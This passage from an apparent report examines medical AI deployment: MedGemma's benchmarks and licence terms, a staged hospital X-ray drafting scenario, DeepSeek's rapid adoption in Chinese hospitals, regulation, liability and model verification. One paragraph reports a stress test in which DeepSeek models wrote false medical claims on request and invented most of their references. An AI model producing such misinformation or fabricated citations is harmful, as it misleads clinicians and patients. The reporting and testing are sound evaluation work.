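| MedGemma 1, 2025 | 4B for text and images; 27B in text-only and combined versions | Answers questions about medical text and images such as X-rays |
| MedGemma 1.5, January 2026 | 4B | CT and MRI scans, whole pathology slides, comparison of chest X-rays over time |
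| MedGemma 2, December 3, 2026 | 26B for servers; E4B for phones and laptops | Looks up patient records and uses other programs; E4B also transcribes recorded dictation |

*Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) describes the newest models as something developers can use to build clinical tools. The Taiwanese news report *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (自由時報, 2026) gives Google's test results. The 26B model completed 86.3% of the tasks in MedAgentBench, which include multi-step record searches and medical orders, and got 72.8% of clinical formula calculations right in another test. The smaller E4B model scored 53.3% and 59.1% on the same two tests. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the small model scored 82.3%, up from 69.1% for its predecessor, according to *MedGemma 2* (Redacción Médica, 2026).

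Exam scores reveal little about how well a model describes an X-ray. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao et al., 2026) measures this ability with RadGraph F1, which scores the overlap between the findings in the model's report and the radiologist's from 0 to 100. On 912 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, MedGemma 1.5 scored 27.2, up from 21.9 for version 1. Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.8. Two good reports can mention different details, so a score of 27 doesn't mean that 73% of the statements were wrong. MedGemma had also trained on other reports from the same collection, so some of its lead over Gemini may come from learning their style.

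A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of test images and labels. MedGemma 1.5 averaged 89.5 out of 100 for five common findings on one set from MIMIC-CXR and 41.5 on another. In the first set, radiologists had checked the labels, and the researchers excluded missing and uncertain ones. In the second, the researchers used the original labels and counted missing and uncertain ones as negative. Sellergren and colleagues also report that changing the prompt sometimes had a significant effect.

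To test version 1, Google asked a radiologist, who knew which reports came from the model, to compare its drafts with the original reports on 306 chest X-rays. The draft would have led to the same clinical decision or a better one in 81% of cases, and a worse one in 19%. According to a clinician cited in InfoQ's *Google Releases MedGemma* (2025), version 1 described the X-ray of a patient with confirmed tuberculosis as normal. One image can't establish an error rate, but a hospital would need to check for this sort of mistake.

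Google's *MedGemma*, a developer guide to versions 1 and 1.5, says the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" for interpreting images and will probably need *fine-tuning*, further training for a particular task. 自由時報 reports that Google also warns against using MedGemma 2's output directly for diagnosis, treatment advice or decisions about patient care.

### What the terms of use require

MedGemma's code is under Apache 2.0, but its weights are under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024). According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, these terms still apply to MedGemma 2, although Google built it on Gemma 4, a general model under Apache 2.0. ScanCode LicenseDB classes the terms as "Proprietary Free" in its entry *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use 2024*. Developers accept them with a click on Hugging Face,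 and Google processes access requests immediately.

#### Clinical use and authorization

Google's terms don't forbid clinical use, which Google defines as "any use in diagnosis or treatment of patients", including in a research study. But anyone who copies or distributes the model or an adapted version must "when applicable, seek" authorization from the relevant health regulator for research, clinical use and marketing.

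The terms don't define when authorization is applicable, so this depends on local law. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets them as requiring medical device approval for any direct use in diagnosis or treatment, which is stricter than the text. The difference matters for an EU hospital that meets the conditions for an in-house device, because it doesn't need authorization, and in a country that doesn't regulate medical software, where the clause may require nothing. A company that has applied to the FDA and is waiting for an answer couldn't use the word "seek" to justify selling its product, because a separate clause prohibits any use that breaks the law.

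#### Restrictions on later users

A hospital that adapts MedGemma and shares the result with a neighboring hospital must write Google's use restrictions into an enforceable agreement, supply a copy of the terms and mark the files it changed. Letting the neighbor use the model through a website also counts as distribution. The restrictions extend to a new model trained on MedGemma's output to imitate it. However, the output itself is exempt, so a radiologist can put MedGemma's draft report in a patient's record without attaching Google's terms.

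The terms incorporate Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bans unlicensed medical practice and automated decisions in healthcare. A hospital that released reports on apparently normal X-rays without a radiologist's review might violate the ban on automated decisions. The scope of that ban is uncertain because it appears in a list of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead".

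#### Who counts as the manufacturer

Users must avoid any use that could lead a regulator to consider Google the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google reasonably concludes that someone's use is likely to have this effect, it can end the agreement, and the user must delete every copy, including adapted versions. A company could therefore lose a component of its authorized product without having broken any other term.

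A private contract can't determine who the manufacturer is, because regulators look at what a supplier offers and how the supplier promotes it. Google DeepMind states that MedGemma's outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, but it also lists support for "triaging, and clinical decisions" among possible uses. Google could argue that MedGemma is a starting point for developers, who must adapt and validate it. That argument seems reasonable for a model that needs so much further work, but it would be weaker if Google promoted the unmodified model to doctors.

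#### Disclaimers

Google supplies the models "as is" and limits its liability as far as the law allows. Users are solely responsible for the output. They must also cover Google's costs if their use of the model injures someone and leads to a claim against Google. The terms don't oblige Google to investigate a hospital's complaint, warn other users of a fault or help with an application for authorization. An FDA master file, if Google chose to submit one, could fill part of this gap. Otherwise, whoever builds the medical product has to do the regulatory work.

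### A hospital program that drafts X-ray reports

Suppose a hospital team fine-tunes MedGemma 1.5 on 40,000 of its own chest X-rays and their reports. The fine-tuned model will write a draft report for each new X-ray, and a radiologist will correct and sign it. The team plans to test the model on stored X-rays, run it on new ones without using its drafts in patient care, study how radiologists use the drafts, and then put it into routine use.

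#### Stored scans

The team runs the program on 2,000 X-rays from patients whose images it didn't use in training, and radiologists mark each omission and false statement. An overlap score such as RadGraph F1 isn't enough, because it can give a missed pneumothorax no more weight than a missed old rib fracture.

Sensitivity is hard to measure for rare findings. If 1% of the 2,000 X-rays in a test show a pneumothorax, the test has only 20 such cases. A program that detects 18 of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The team would need to add more X-rays with pneumothorax to get a useful estimate.

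The hospital's old reports can also lead the program to produce unfounded comparisons. Radiologists often write that a finding is unchanged since the last X-ray. If the program trains on such sentences but receives only today's image, it may produce them with no basis. Sellergren and colleagues removed statements about change over time from chest X-ray reports during pretraining. The hospital could do the same, or it could give the program the earlier image as well. Even with both images, MedGemma 1.5 averaged only 65.7% in classifying conditions as improved, stable or worsened.

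In the United States, an *institutional review board* (a type of ethics committee) normally reviews federally funded research on identifiable records or confirms that it is exempt. Many hospitals apply this rule to all research. Privacy law generally requires the patients' permission, a waiver or the removal of identifying details. The FDA's rules on investigational devices rarely require an application at this stage, because the software is not used in anyone's care.

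In the European Union, the team needs a legal basis under privacy law for using the data and, depending on the country, an ethics committee's approval. The MDR's rules on clinical investigations generally don't apply to tests on stored scans. In both the EU and the United States, the hospital and its lead researcher are responsible for the data and the conduct of the study.

#### Silent running

The program now processes each new X-ray as it arrives, but the drafts go to a folder that the doctors treating the patients can't open. This reveals problems that may not appear in a carefully selected archive. The program might receive side views or X-rays of children, or finish a draft after the radiologist has signed the report.

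The team also needs a plan for drafts that seem to reveal a doctor's mistake. Suppose a researcher notices that the program has described a possible lung tumor that the radiologist's report doesn't mention. Saying nothing could harm the patient, but once the researcher calls the radiologist, the program has affected care. The team might have researchers wait a month before opening drafts. That would be too late to help someone with a pneumothorax, but it could still help someone with a tumor, so the protocol would still have to state who checks such findings and contacts the patient's doctor.

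US rules exempt many studies of noninvasive diagnostic devices from the investigational device requirements if doctors confirm the diagnosis by an established method. A silent study usually qualifies because the radiologist reads the X-ray as normal. The review board still examines the study and may waive individual consent if the risk is minimal.

EU law is harder to apply here. The MDR defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation that involves human subjects and assesses a device's safety or performance. The team is assessing performance, but it is open to interpretation whether patients are subjects when a program only processes their X-rays in the background. The team should ask the ethics committee and national authority before it begins.

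The hospital is responsible for keeping the drafts hidden and for following up on findings. The radiologist remains responsible for the report, which the program has not influenced.

#### A study in which radiologists see the drafts

In the third stage, radiologists receive draft reports for a random half of the X-rays and write the rest from scratch. Independent radiologists then reread a sample from both halves. If the average reading time falls from four minutes to two, the team has to find out whether radiologists are typing less or looking less carefully. A radiologist who would have noticed a small pneumothorax might miss it after reading a fluent draft that doesn't mention it.

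The prototype is first used as a device when a radiologist reporting on a patient receives one of its drafts. It may have met the legal definition of a device earlier, because the team intended it for diagnosis, but it could not affect care while the drafts were hidden. Clinical use under Google's terms also begins at that point, because Google's definition includes research studies.

In the United States, the program is now an *investigational device*, a device under study in patients. The exemption for confirmed diagnoses is harder to claim, because the draft may have influenced the reading meant to confirm it. If the exemption doesn't apply, the review board considers whether the study poses a significant risk. If it does, the team needs the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption, before the study starts. If it doesn't, the team doesn't have to apply to the FDA, but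 it must still get the board's approval, obtain consent unless the board waives it, and monitor the study.

In the European Union, a study meant to support a CE mark needs an application to the national authority and an ethics review. Patients must give informed consent and have a right to compensation for harm. For a noninvasive device in class IIa or IIb, the study can generally start once the authority has validated the application, if the ethics committee hasn't objected. A study of a class III device needs the authority's explicit permission. If the hospital isn't seeking a CE mark, a shorter list of MDR protections applies, along with national rules. The Leipzig developers believe a hospital can run such tests on a true in-house device without the device authority's approval.

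The hospital is the *sponsor*, the organization that initiates the study, and is responsible for the study's design and for reporting serious harm. The radiologists are responsible for the reports they sign.

#### Routine use

Permission for a study covers only that study. If the results are good and the hospital leaves the drafts on after the study ends, it has moved into routine use without authorization. This is easy to overlook because nothing changes on the radiologists' screens.

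In the United States, which has no in-house exemption, the program needs FDA authorization even though a radiologist signs every report. The hospital can apply for authorization itself or find a company to act as manufacturer.

An EU hospital must either use a CE-marked product or meet the Article 5(5) conditions for in-house devices. If companies already sell certified report-drafting programs, the team's work on fine-tuning won't justify using its own program.

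The program can also become less reliable after a successful study. The hospital may buy a new X-ray machine, or radiologists may correct fewer drafts as they come to trust them. The hospital could track how often radiologists make corrections and have a second radiologist reread a random sample each month. Switching to MedGemma 2 would be a bigger problem. The new model might write better reports, but the team's results apply to its adapted version of MedGemma 1.5, so the team would have to repeat much of the testing first.

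If the hospital is the manufacturer, it is responsible for both the program's design and how its staff use it. If a company obtains authorization and sells the program, the company takes over the manufacturer's duties.

### The deployments that Google showcases

Google lists several projects under "Real-world clinical applications", separately from "Community prototypes". The prototypes include winners of a competition that drew more than 850 teams, according to Google's *Announcing the winners of the MedGemma Impact Challenge*. Google describes each clinical project in one line and doesn't mention validation or approval by a local regulator. The organizations may have both and publish the details elsewhere, but these descriptions don't show whether a project is in routine use or still in a supervised study.

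#### Zambia

Dawa Health screens for cervical cancer in Zambia using MedSigLIP, Google's open model for turning medical images into features. Google Research's *Spotlight on innovation* reports that midwives use the tool and that it won first place in a Google-sponsored competition. The prize doesn't establish how many cancers the tool finds. *Dawa Health is Using Chatbots and Motorbikes to Get Women Screened* (2026), by TogetHER for Health, one of the project's funders, describes a broader service that combines AI chatbots with self-testing kits, delivered by motorbike, for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. A woman who takes an HPV test therefore doesn't depend on the image model alone.

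Google gives no accuracy figures for the image tool and doesn't say whether a Zambian authority has reviewed it. Phiri and Parham's study of a different AI tool shows what local validation can involve. They tested automated visual evaluation, which helps health workers judge whether a cervix looks abnormal, in government clinics in Zambia and four other African countries. They checked its results against tissue samples and compared it with naked-eye inspection. Their results apply only to that tool, but a similar study could measure how well Dawa's works.

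#### India

Visilant uses MedGemma to expand access to eye care in India. Google doesn't say which eye diseases the tool covers, how accurate it is, whether a doctor checks its output or whether it has regulatory approval. These details matter because a tool that helps a health worker take a usable photograph carries much less risk than one that decides who needs surgery.

The All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is at an earlier stage. According to 自由時報, it is developing and evaluating tools for outpatient triage and skin screening with MedGemma and other Google models. The article gives no results.

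#### Uganda and Tanzania

Google describes Crane AI Labs' project as an offline deployment of MedGemma for health workers in rural Uganda. The description doesn't specify the model version, the tasks or who checks the answers, and it gives no information on validation or local approval.

Working offline keeps patient data on the device and suits clinics with poor connections, but a developer can't collect examples of errors or send a correction until the device reconnects. The compressed version of MedGemma 2 for phones needs only about 4 to 5 GB of memory. Faisal reports that Google has published no accuracy scores for it. A team that adopted it would have to run its own tests, because scores for the full version may not apply.

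In Tanzania, Jacaranda Health has fine-tuned MedGemma to support local languages in a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Women report symptoms and receive advice that nurses have approved, according to 自由時報. Google's one-line descriptions of the other African projects don't mention a human check. The 自由時報 report doesn't give error rates or mention a regulator.

### Access where specialists are scarce

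Where there are few specialists, the alternative to an imperfect AI tool may be no examination at all. The Royal Academy of Engineering reports in its profile of Dawa Health's founders that cervical cancer kills more than 350,000 people a year, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Long journeys, stigma and clinic backlogs delay treatment in Zambia. A midwife with a phone could reach women who would otherwise never see a gynecologist. Requiring the same paperwork as for a product in Boston could keep the tool from them for years.

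How much a tool helps depends on what happens after the test. Suppose midwives screen 10,000 women, of whom 200 have changes that need treatment. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity would find 160 of these women and miss 40. It would also flag 1,470 women who don't need treatment. The nearest clinic would have 1,630 women to examine, which would take about a year at 30 a week. If nobody would otherwise have screened them, finding 160 is a large benefit, but only for those the clinic manages to treat.

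Uppsala University's *AI-supported cervical cancer screening tested in Kenya and Tanzania* (2025) reports such losses. Some of the Tanzanian women in the study did not return, and later checks of their samples found changes that needed treatment. The University of Helsinki's *AI for equitable diagnostics in women's health* reports an international team's conclusion that AI can improve access only alongside investment in infrastructure, staff and community engagement.

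The main objection to lighter oversight is that the risk falls on the same patients who lack specialists. In the X-ray example, a radiologist can correct a bad draft, but a health worker in a rural clinic may have nobody to ask, and a woman who gets a false negative may not be tested again for years. Google's terms offer little extra protection if local law doesn't require authorization for the software. A developer may also have trained the tool on data from patients and equipment unlike those in the clinic, so local testing matters more there than in a well-staffed hospital.

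The shortage of specialists is a good reason to accept a tool that is less accurate than a specialist, and to simplify paperwork that adds little to safety. But the tool still needs local validation, because without it nobody knows whether the tool is better than the care patients already get. Clinics without a specialist could continue their usual screening while the tool analyzed a few hundred images without showing health workers its results. Specialists elsewhere could read the same images and compare their findings with the tool's before anyone relied on it.

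## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals: a general model deployed ahead of review

Unlike MedGemma, DeepSeek's models are general-purpose, but hundreds of Chinese hospitals installed them within a few months. The company, based in Hangzhou, released its open-weight language model R1 on January 20, 2025. According to *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first announcement by one of China's top 100 hospitals came on February 10. By March 10, 33 of the 100 had announced that they were using a DeepSeek model.

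### Why hospitals could install it so quickly

Proprietary models such as GPT usually run on their developers' computers, so a hospital that uses them has to send patient data to another company. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, call this a core barrier to clinical use, because these models don't meet requirements to keep medical data local. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a hospital can run the model on its own servers and connect it to patient records without sending the records elsewhere.

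DeepSeek also allows free commercial use and further development, so hospitals didn't have to negotiate a license, and software companies could build the model into systems and sell them to hospitals. Hospitals still had to pay for hardware and staff. Jiang and colleagues add that publicity on social media pressured hospitals to adopt the model quickly to avoid looking technologically backward.

Government policy encouraged hospitals to adopt AI but didn't require it. In November 2024, China's health authorities published a list of 84 possible uses of AI in health care. An English-language article later claimed that the National Health Commission had ordered all tertiary hospitals, the highest of China's three levels, to adopt AI by 2025. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, found no basis for this claim.

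About 90 hospitals were using DeepSeek by late February 2025, at least 300 by early March and more than 830 by June. Wang and Zhou report that 445 of the 830 were tertiary hospitals. These totals come mainly from hospitals' own news and count an appointment chatbot the same as a diagnostic aid. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, disputes the common account of DeepSeek's rapid spread across China in general.

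### What the top 100 hospitals disclosed

Jiang and colleagues selected the 100 hospitals using a 2023 national ranking. They searched each hospital's website and its official account on the messaging app WeChat on May 20 and June 28, 2025. They included announcements that confirmed a deployment and gave some detail about its use, performance, risks or management. They excluded plans and general articles about DeepSeek. One researcher coded the announcements and another checked every entry.

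They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. Hospitals intended 35 of them (60%) to help with diagnosis and 23 (40%) to recommend treatment or medication. Half were for clinical notes and other records, and 48% were for coordinating appointments. Many had more than one purpose. In 41 cases the announcement didn't limit the model's use to a specialty, such as lung disease or pediatrics, and in 32 it didn't identify the version of DeepSeek.

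Only 21 announcements (36%) mentioned an assessment before deployment, 13 (22%) gave results, and five (9%) named risks and countermeasures. None described the test cases, the evaluation method or how the hospital calculated its figures. One announcement reported 100% accuracy on pathology slides without disease. Readers can't judge this figure without the results for diseased slides, because a program that called every slide normal would also score 100%.

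The researchers also searched two databases for studies that had tested DeepSeek on clinical cases rather than exam questions, and found 27. The results were less favorable than the hospitals' own:

| | Hospital announcements | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in diagnosis | 90–100% | 62–92.5% |
| Accuracy in treatment advice | 85–95% | 63.9–87% |
| Mentioned inappropriate recommendations as a risk | 1 of 58 | 13 of 27 |
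| Mentioned invented information as a risk | 5 of 58 | 2 of 27 |

The hospitals may have tested the model on easier cases, or adapted it well to their own patients. The published studies are not a firm standard either, because most used simulated cases, the median test set had only 21 cases, and none tested a system that one of the hospitals had installed. According to Zhang (2026), a later review of DeepSeek research, the evidence is still mostly low-quality and based on simulations.

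The hospital survey's main limitation is that it counts public announcements. A hospital might have tested its system thoroughly without publishing the results, so some of the 64% that mentioned no assessment may have done one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but believe most hospitals had too little time for a comprehensive assessment. That is plausible for the 37 deployments announced by March 10, within seven weeks of R1's release, but less plausible for those announced in May or June.

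An announcement also doesn't show how often doctors use a system or follow its advice. Liu, Xie and colleagues surveyed medical professionals at 102 institutions about using DeepSeek for clinical notes, because there was little real-world evidence on this. The survey ended in June 2025 and didn't cover hospitals outside the top 100, which may have tested less because they usually have fewer specialists. By October 2026, more hospitals were developing their own language models, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026).

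### The warning in JAMA and the case for adoption

In 2025, Wong Tien Yin, an ophthalmologist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and three coauthors asked in *JAMA* whether hospitals had adopted DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* summarizes their concerns. DeepSeek can produce convincing but false statements, and a doctor who trusts them may make a wrong diagnosis. A more cautious doctor has to check the output, which may take too long in an urgent case.

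Wong and his coauthors also warn that a hospital running the model locally keeps patient data in the hospital but has to protect the system itself, and many hospitals lack the cybersecurity staff and equipment to do so. Patients can also ask DeepSeek for advice on their phones, and those with complex illnesses and no regular doctor may act on a wrong answer.

One argument for adoption is China's shortage of doctors outside the big cities. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that tertiary hospitals are about 10% of all hospitals but handled half of all admissions in 2024. Many rural patients bypass local clinics because they don't trust them, sometimes with good reason. In a study published in 2020, as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. The government wants all primary care providers to use AI diagnostic tools by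 2030.

Hospitals also report large savings in staff time. One in Xuzhou said that automated calls had cut a round of patient follow-up from seven hours to 10 minutes. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a letter by Chen and Miao, cites a 40-fold gain in follow-up efficiency, which may be the same example. Even if these savings are real, they don't show that DeepSeek improves diagnosis. Chen and Zhang wrote in *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals* (February 2025) that DeepSeek was already enhancing diagnostic accuracy, but the earliest study of its performance that Jiang and colleagues found appeared on February 28.

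The shortage of doctors is a better argument for AI in village clinics than in the top 100 hospitals, which have some of China's best specialists. Even in places with few specialists, a model can improve one part of care and worsen another. The Wire China describes a study in Luohe, a small city, in which Baidu's Ernie Bot diagnosed asthma and unstable angina correctly 77% of the time, compared with 25% for local physicians. But Ernie Bot also requested unnecessary tests and prescribed inappropriate drugs at high rates.

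Wong considers AI essential for Chinese health care. He led a study in which primary care doctors identified diabetic eye disease faster and more accurately with the help of a screening model. But he objects that nobody has clearly defined how hospitals should train, test and monitor a language model. He also fears that a serious accident could destroy trust and delay medical AI by years. That risk is a good reason for hospitals to begin with paperwork and follow-up calls, where mistakes are usually easier to correct, and to test diagnostic uses before adopting them.

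### A test on real patient records

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek on hospital records, which are messier than exam questions. Ten hospitals in seven provinces each submitted 20 randomly chosen inpatient records from January 2025. The researchers selected 50 of these records, covering 14 specialties. They excluded cases that depended on reading a scan directly, because the DeepSeek models could not process images.

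The researchers tested DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, its reasoning model R1, and five configurations of OpenAI's models. Each model received a patient's admission notes, without the diagnosis, and had to suggest one. Two doctors from the relevant specialty scored each answer without knowing which model had written it. Three admission notes were too ambiguous to use, leaving 47 for this test.

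R1 and the best OpenAI configuration each gave a fully correct diagnosis in 30 of the 47 cases (64%), and V3 did so in 28 (60%). The differences among the seven were not statistically significant. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for R1 runs from about 50% to 76%.

In the other 36% of cases, R1 gave at most three completely wrong diagnoses, and no other model gave more than three overall. The doctors most often marked answers down for leaving out a condition, such as recognizing acute heart failure but not the patient's high blood pressure. Other answers went beyond the evidence, for example by naming a specific type of ovarian tumor when the notes established only that it was benign. A doctor might easily correct such an answer, or might stop looking once the main diagnosis seemed right. The study can't show which happens more often, because no doctors in it used the models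 to treat patients.

R1 did better with information already in the record. It answered 97.7% of questions correctly when extracting facts from discharge summaries and 83.5% when summarizing them. These results support using it to draft notes, as long as somebody checks the drafts.

The researchers also tried to get the models to write false medical claims, such as that smoking is healthy, and support them with references. R1 complied in 49 of 50 cases and V3 in all 50. Of the references V3 supplied, 73% did not exist. These results show that the models' safeguards were weak, but the test did not measure how often the models would invent a reference when a doctor asked an honest question.

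The study appeared in November 2026, but the researchers queried the models between February 27 and March 12, 2025. They used DeepSeek's online service and English translations of the Chinese records. The results are therefore most relevant to hospitals' first deployments. They don't establish the accuracy of a newer model, or of a local copy that a hospital has customized and uses in Chinese.

### When diagnostic software is a device in China

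China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates medical devices, while the National Health Commission supervises how hospitals use AI. According to *National Medical Products Administration, Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Mok, 2021), the NMPA defines AI medical software as standalone software that uses AI to process medical device data for a medical purpose. These data include CT scans, ECGs and, in special cases, images from ordinary equipment, such as a photograph of a rash that a doctor will use for diagnosis.

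Software that uses no medical device data, only information such as a patient's description of symptoms or the conclusions of a test report, is not regulated as a device. If it combines such information with medical device data, it can be one. R1 may therefore fall outside the device rules even when a hospital uses it to suggest a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, from a doctor's notes and a radiologist's written report. If the hospital adds a program that analyzes the X-ray itself, the combined system would probably be a device. Laboratory values are harder to classify, because a medical device produces them but the conclusions of a test report don't count as device data.

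The class depends on the software's role and on how well established its algorithm is. If the algorithm's safety and effectiveness are not yet fully proven, software that supports decisions, for instance by characterizing a lesion or recommending a drug, is in Class III, the highest-risk class, and software that only processes data or takes measurements is in Class II. For established algorithms, the NMPA's device catalog determines the class.

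Devices in both classes need registration. The NMPA registers Class III and imported devices, while provincial regulators register Class II devices made in China. The developer must submit a clinical evaluation, a description of the algorithm, and evidence about the training data and risks. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, explains that a registered product may not keep learning from patients in clinical use unless the NMPA approves the changes. A hospital that fine-tuned a registered product on its own records could therefore need a new review.

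Many companies do register their software. By October 2025, the NMPA had approved more than 110 standalone Class III products based on deep learning, according to 经济参考报's *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026). Most of the examples in the article have narrow tasks, such as finding abnormal cells in cervical samples. In 2026, the first product based on a large medical model entered the NMPA's special review for innovative devices, which is not itself an approval. The product, from United Imaging Intelligence, looks for several diseases on chest CT scans.

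It is unclear when a locally installed DeepSeek model needs registration. Wang and Zhou argue that a product containing DeepSeek should be regulated as a device if it processes medical data for a medical purpose and doctors rely mainly on its recommendations. They think DeepSeek currently mostly provides information and advice, while doctors make the decisions. However, their reliance test comes from US guidance and isn't part of the NMPA's definition. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that software that analyzes scans falls outside the device rules just because a doctor signs off on its output.

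Wang and Zhou also say that registration takes a long time and would be difficult for each hospital's version, but that without it nobody outside the hospital has to check the system. The Chinese paper *医用人工智能大模型分类管理技术探讨* proposes definitions and categories for large medical models.

### What regulators had done by late 2026

Chinese rules on online medical care have prohibited automatic AI prescriptions since 2022. In February 2025, as hospitals were installing DeepSeek, the medical insurance authority in Hunan province repeated the ban in a notice about pharmacies. National rules also require a qualified doctor to make the final diagnosis. These rules limit what a hospital may do with DeepSeek's output, but they don't require the hospital to measure how often the output is wrong.

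In March 2025, medical law and ethics specialists published a consensus calling on hospitals to assess their clinical needs, data and equipment, and legal and ethical risks before deploying DeepSeek. The consensus is professional guidance, not law. In August 2026, a national ethics body issued guidelines for research on AI medical imaging. They prohibit exaggerated claims about a model's performance, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), and state that AI output may not serve as the final diagnosis. The guidelines would not cover a text model that never reads scans.

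The NMPA has tried to speed up the registration of innovative products while making inspections more detailed. It promised developers of advanced devices, including AI, more technical guidance and better communication with reviewers in 国家药监局's *关于发布优化全生命周期监管支持高端医疗器械创新发展有关举措的公告* (2025). New inspection guidelines for standalone medical software took effect on November 1, 2026. They contain 203 items, 41 of them critical, according to 中国新闻网's *国家药监局印发《医疗器械生产质量管理规范独立软件检查指导原则》* (2026). On November 10, the NMPA's inspection center added guidance for AI devices, according to 医疗器械创新网's *《人工智能医疗器械检查要点》发布* (2026).

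These inspections are for companies that register or manufacture devices, so inspectors might not learn of a hospital that downloads DeepSeek and never registers it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also focus on AI service providers, and Jiang and colleagues want regulators to extend those rules to hospitals. 经济参考报 mentions newer NMPA rules on large medical models, but it is unclear whether these apply to a general model that a hospital installs itself.

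No authority appears to have publicly found that a hospital's DeepSeek deployment broke the rules. Chambers reports that authorities have penalized the use of unregistered AI medical software, for which the law allows confiscation, fines and suspension of business. It also reports no publicly known warnings, recalls or other regulatory interventions specific to healthcare AI as of August 2026. The lack of a public finding doesn't mean a regulator has reviewed these systems and found them lawful.

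### Liability under Chinese law

Wang and Zhou's legal analysis concludes that if a locally installed DeepSeek model contributes to a misdiagnosis, the hospital and its doctors are more likely to be liable for faulty treatment than anyone is for a defective product. China's Civil Code has separate rules for the two:

- **Treatment.** The patient generally has to prove that the hospital or its staff were at fault and that this caused the harm. The hospital pays, but it can seek reimbursement from a doctor who acted with gross negligence.
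- **Products.** The producer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. The patient still has to prove the defect and its connection to the harm. If the product is a medical device, the patient can also claim directly from the hospital, which can then pursue the producer.

Wang and Zhou propose judging treatment by what a reasonable doctor would have done. A doctor may be at fault for accepting an obviously wrong recommendation without checking it, or for ignoring a sound one without good reason. A hospital can also be at fault if it doesn't train its staff or maintain the system.

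A product liability claim against DeepSeek would be harder because it gives its weights away and doesn't offer them as a medical device. According to Chambers, Chinese law defines a product mainly by whether it is meant for sale, so a free download might not qualify. A company that had sold the hospital a diagnostic system built on DeepSeek would be easier to sue.

A hospital may also be liable for violating a patient's right to informed consent if its doctors don't adequately explain a treatment and its risks, including AI's role where it matters. If the hospital trains its copy of DeepSeek on old patient records, it has to comply with privacy law even if the data never leave the building.

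In 2025, Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of court decisions and found no medical liability dispute caused by AI medical software. A widely shared report invented a case in which a family sued in a Beijing court for 3 million yuan over an AI misdiagnosis. As of August 2026, Chambers listed no precedent involving an AI system too opaque for experts to examine, and no lawsuit over a hospital's use of DeepSeek appears to have become public since.

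Patients may still have been harmed. Chinese doctors have an explicit duty to disclose AI use only in limited situations, such as surgery with an AI system, so a patient with a wrong diagnosis may never learn that a model suggested it.

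## How a hospital can verify the model it runs

Many of the Chinese hospitals' DeepSeek announcements didn't give the model's version, so readers couldn't tell which published tests were relevant. A version number would have helped but wouldn't have been enough, because two hospitals can run the same version in ways that give different answers.

### What a test result applies to

A test result applies to one *configuration*, the exact combination of model, software, settings and equipment that the testers used. The table shows the main parts of a configuration for a program that drafts chest X-ray reports. Several examples come from Google's model card for MedGemma 1.5, which a user has reposted on Hugging Face.

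| Part | Example | How a change could affect the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | MedGemma 1.5, not version 1 | The two versions learned from different training |
| Code | The library that loads and runs the model | An update may process text or images differently |
| Image preprocessing | Resizing each X-ray to 896 × 896 pixels | Poor resizing could blur the thin edge of a collapsed lung |
| Prompt | "Describe this X-ray" | If the prompt asks only about pneumonia, the draft may omit a fracture |
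| Numerical precision | 16 bits for each weight | Rounding the weights more coarsely changes the calculations |
| Hardware | The type of graphics processor | Processors may round intermediate results differently |

Precision matters most when somebody compresses a model, which is called *quantization*. MedGemma 1.5's weights, about 4 billion of them, take up about 8 GB at 16 bits each but only about 2 GB at 4 bits. However, 4 bits can represent only 16 values. If the values available for a group of weights run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5. One such error hardly matters, but billions together may change what the model reports. Rounding differences between processors are usually much smaller, but they can still matter near a threshold, as DEKA found when it compared its insulin dosing program with Tidepool's.

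### A compressed copy from someone else's account

Suppose a hospital wants to draft X-ray reports with MedGemma 1.5, but its server has too little memory for the full model. A technician finds a 4-bit copy on an individual's Hugging Face account and installs it. This is common practice. According to Hugging Face (2026), individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now influence a meaningful share of what typical users can run.

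Google's published scores may not apply to this copy, which could differ from the tested original in several ways:

- The person who made it may have started from version 1, or from a model that somebody had fine-tuned.
- Compression methods differ in which layers they keep at higher precision and in the sample text they use to decide how to round.
- The part that reads images is often in a separate file, which may have a different precision or come from another version.
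- The copy may use a different template for marking where the user's request begins and ends.
- The program that runs the compressed file may resize images in its own way.
- Default settings may make the output more random or cut off a long report.

All of these differences could turn out to be harmless, but the hospital can't know that until somebody tests the copy.

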